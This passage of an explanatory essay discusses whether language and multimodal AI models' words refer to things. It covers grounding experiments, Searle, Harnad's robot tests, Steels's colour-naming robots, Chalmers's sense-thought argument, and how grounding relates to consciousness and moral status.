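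The training used photographs from 1,216 narrow categories, such as crow and parrot, with questions like "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question contained any of the 53 broader category words, such as "bird" or "animal". The combined system still did better than chance when asked whether new photographs contained a bird. When the researchers replaced the language model with one that had random weights, performance fell close to chance. The knowledge that crows are birds must therefore have come from the language model's training text.

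When Xu and colleagues shuffled the labels so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the system no longer used "bird" successfully, so it was not simply applying the rule that anything called a crow is a bird. When they shuffled labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, it did nearly as well as with the original labels. Categories whose members looked more alike were also easier for the system.

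In a smaller test, the researchers exchanged labels between whole categories, such as birds and school supplies. The system scored 51.5 on the broader words, which was not significantly different from its score of 57.5 without the exchange. Chance was 34.7. So a system that has learned to call various school supplies by the names of birds will often call other school supplies "birds". Text taught the model how "bird" relates to "crow", but the labelled photographs determined which things it applied both words to. This fits Harnad's account of how "zebra" inherits its grounding. It counts against the idea that the pattern of relations among words is enough to determine what they refer to, at least in a system whose projector can learn any pairing of words and things.

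Han and colleagues studied which kinds of text best prepare a model to use pictures. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then gave each one a vision network and further training that included a million captioned pictures. Text rich in code, mathematics and science helped with visual questions that require reasoning, and the benefit kept growing until such text made up about three-quarters of the mixture. A little text describing the visual world was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Recognising objects and reading text in pictures depended more on the vision network and the later training with pictures.

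The differences were modest, with average scores ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures of reasoning and visual text in the main search. The researchers also used one random seed throughout. Every model had trained on pictures before these tests, so the results show what text contributes to learning from pictures, not that a model trained only on text can already see. They do suggest that images mainly add recognition, which Harnad thinks text cannot supply.

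### Are pixels only more tokens?

In 1980, Searle imagined his Chinese room inside a robot. Signals from the robot's camera would reach him as more Chinese characters. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, and he would understand no more than before. The same objection applies to a projector, which turns a picture into the kind of vectors that a language model receives for words.

One can reply that pictures, unlike words, are not arbitrary, because a photograph depends on how its subject looks. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pictures contain more information about the world, but deny that this is enough for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict how the recordings continue. The network's words would have rich connections with sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be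 learning, as a language model does, from records of people's interactions with the world rather than from its own.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. It isn't necessary because they think a text-trained model can meet their two conditions, carrying information about the world and having the function of doing so. It isn't sufficient because a model trained on images may fail the second condition. In their 2023 preprint, they gave CLIP as an example, arguing that nothing in its training gives its states a function that depends on how the world is.

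The claim about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about fine-tuning. When a rater prefers "five" to "four" as the number of a cat's toes, the rater's judgement connects the model with cats. A person who captions a photograph "a cat" also makes a judgement about a cat, and CLIP's training rewards states that help to match the photograph with the caption. If the rater's judgement can give a state the function of tracking cats, the captioner's should be able to as well. CLIP would then be a poor example, though it wouldn't follow that images are necessary for meaning.

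The philosopher Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that a digital image is a sequence of numbers, so one could write it out as text and give it to a text-trained model. If that model processed the text as well as a multimodal model processes the image, it would be odd if only the multimodal model could have sensory concepts. Chalmers considers three answers: neither model has such concepts, both can, or only the multimodal model does because images play a different role in it. He tentatively prefers the answer that both can. He also notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image input usually scored similarly on exams such as those for law school, so any difference in their concepts had little effect on those scores.

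### Why Harnad wants a robot

Harnad distinguishes two forms of the Turing test. To pass T2, the only one a chatbot can attempt, a system must be able to correspond with people for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a person. To pass T3, it must also be able to do what people do with the things they talk about, such as recognising, sorting and handling them, so it has to be a robot.

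He requires T3 partly because he thinks T2 doesn't test whether a system can connect its words to things itself. A system could write perfect letters about mushrooms while its readers supplied the whole connection between the words and mushrooms. To pass T3, a robot would have to go into the woods and pick the safe mushrooms.

His other reason is that Searle's argument fails against T3. The argument requires Searle to do everything the system does, but a camera responds to light, and nobody can do that by following rules for symbols. If Searle uses his own eyes instead of the camera, he sees what the characters are about. If he receives only the camera's output, he is just one part of the robot, and his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand.

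This rebuts one objection to robots, but it doesn't show that a T3 robot would mean anything. T3 may also be too strict. A person paralysed from birth can't pick mushrooms but can mean what they say about them, so meaning can't require the ability to do everything most people can do. Harnad could accept that and still insist that meaning requires some direct contact with things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body doesn't guarantee grounding either. Their example is SayCan, a system that connects a language model to a robot. Given "bring me an apple", the language model produces steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other parts of the system move the robot. The language model is not trained on whether the robot succeeds, so attaching a robot does nothing to ground its words.

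They contrast it with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent had to pick up the dax. Training rewarded success, so the word came to guide what the agent did with the object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words refer, though only to things in its virtual world. In these examples, reference depends on whether success with things shapes the states that produce the words.

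### Steels's robots

In 2008, the computer scientist Luc Steels published a chapter titled *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* His evidence came from robots that invent words by playing language games. In a colour game, two robots view the same coloured samples. One chooses a sample, finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, and produces a word for that category. The other points to the sample it matches with the word. If this is the sample the first robot chose, both strengthen the link between word and category. Otherwise, the first robot points to the correct sample, and the second adjusts its category or learns the new word.

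Over many games, a population of robots develops a shared set of colour words without a programmer telling them which colours to name or which words to use. Each robot can use its words to pick out real colour samples, so the words are connected to things in the world, unlike those in a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Steels concluded that artificial systems can create their own meanings, and that researchers should move on to studying how more complex languages develop.

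Whether this counts as a solution depends on how much a designer may supply. In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed that a solution must not build any meanings into the system or provide them from outside. Steels's team chose the game, gave the robots a way of sensing colour and decided what counted as success. A critic can say that the robots' words therefore get their meaning from the designers. But evolution gave human infants colour vision and an interest in what other people are looking at, and few would say that a child's words get their meaning from evolution.

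Harnad's requirement that a system match the whole range of human abilities is a stronger reason for doubt. A robot that can name colour samples can do very little else with colours. It cannot use them to judge whether fruit is ripe, interpret a traffic light or recognise embarrassment. The robots have solved a small part of the problem if meaning comes in degrees, as Piantadosi and Hill think, but they are far from solving it if Harnad's requirement is right.

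### Would grounded words still need feeling?

Harnad doesn't think that passing T3 would guarantee meaning. In his 2003 encyclopedia entry, he allows that a robot could live among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from them, and still not mean anything by its words. The words would be grounded, because the robot could connect them with the right things without anyone's help. But Harnad thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something, so if the robot felt nothing, its words would mean nothing to it.

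Searle reaches a similar position by distinguishing intrinsic from derived intentionality, much as Harnad distinguishes a word in somebody's thoughts from a word in a closed book. A thirsty person's desire is intrinsically about water, whereas a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality. Calling a lawn thirsty is only a manner of speaking, since a lawn has no desires. Searle also held that an unconscious state can be intrinsically about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious, so on his view a system that could never be conscious would have no intrinsic meaning.

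The case for requiring feeling is strongest when the question is what words mean *to* somebody, and weaker when the question is whether a state is about something. Neuroscientists explain vision by describing what edge-detecting cells represent, without assuming that the cells feel anything. Searle could say that this is only a manner of speaking, like calling a dry lawn thirsty. But unlike talk of a lawn's thirst, describing what the cells represent helps explain why an animal sometimes sees an edge that isn't there.

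Requiring feeling also makes meaning much harder to test. Harnad accepts that no behavioural test can establish whether another being feels. He thinks T3 is about as much as we can ask of a robot, since we judge one another by the same standard.

### Could something think without ever sensing?

Chalmers challenges an assumption that often lies behind the demand for images or a body. This assumption, which he calls the sense-thought thesis, is that it is impossible for anything to think unless it can sense or once could. He counts a capacity as sensing if it involves input from the environment, sensory experience or picture-like representation. A single possible thinker that had never had any such capacity would refute the thesis.

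Chalmers finds a precedent in the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he exists. Because the man could sense if circumstances allowed, Chalmers instead imagines an artificial system with no senses or mental images. It begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

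In outline, his argument is:

1. We can coherently conceive of such a thinker.
2. What we can coherently conceive is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the reasons proposed so far is convincing.
4. So a thinker without senses is probably possible.

Chalmers spends most of his effort on the third step. One proposed reason is that all concepts are made partly of sensory representations. He accepts this for "red" but not for "two", and thinks the evidence about human concepts favours that division. Another is that all thought depends on connections with one's surroundings. He accepts this for some concepts, such as "water", but sees no reason to extend it to arithmetic. He responds the same way to theories that tie all thought to the body or to action.

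A defender of sensory grounding is more likely to resist the first step, because imagining the system *judging* that one plus one is two already involves imagining that its states have meaning. Someone persuaded by the Chinese dictionary argument will say they can conceive only of a machine producing symbols that people would interpret as arithmetic. Chalmers says his arguments are far from conclusive.

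A more relevant case for language models is Chalmers's "pure thinker/talker", which can also understand and produce text. It could learn to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as people do from newspapers, because Obama is among the causes of those sentences. It could not fully grasp "red", and it would lack the practical understanding involved in riding a bicycle. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. She can answer questions about red but lacks the concept she would gain by seeing it.

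Chalmers does not claim that language models are such thinkers. If he is right, a lack of senses doesn't by itself prevent a model from thinking or its words from referring, but it may limit what the model can think.

### Understanding, consciousness and moral status

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate grounding from these other questions most explicitly. They argue that a language model's states can be about the world, but take no position on whether the model understands language or has any mental properties. They also warn against inferring knowledge or consciousness from grounding. Chalmers separates thinking from sensing. He imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, but notes that his argument could still work if a being could think without conscious experience. Harnad separates grounding from feeling and requires both for meaning. Searle links the questions more closely by making intrinsic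 meaning depend on the possibility of consciousness.

Whether a being has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake, is a separate question. Many philosophers think moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, grounding is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status. A newborn baby has no words to ground, but it can be in pain. Steels's robots connect words with colours, but that is no reason to think switching them off harms them. Other philosophers base moral status partly on having desires or being able to act for reasons. Grounding may matter more on their view, since a desire has to be about something, but a state can be about something without being a desire.

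Different evidence therefore bears on each question. Showing that a model's "cat" feature has the function of tracking cats would support the claim that the feature refers to cats, but would leave open whether the model understands anything about them. If the model reasoned well about cats in unfamiliar situations, that would be evidence of understanding, at least in Queloz and Beckmann's sense. Neither result would show that the model feels anything. Even if it feels nothing, its words could still refer to things, unless Searle is right that reference requires feeling.
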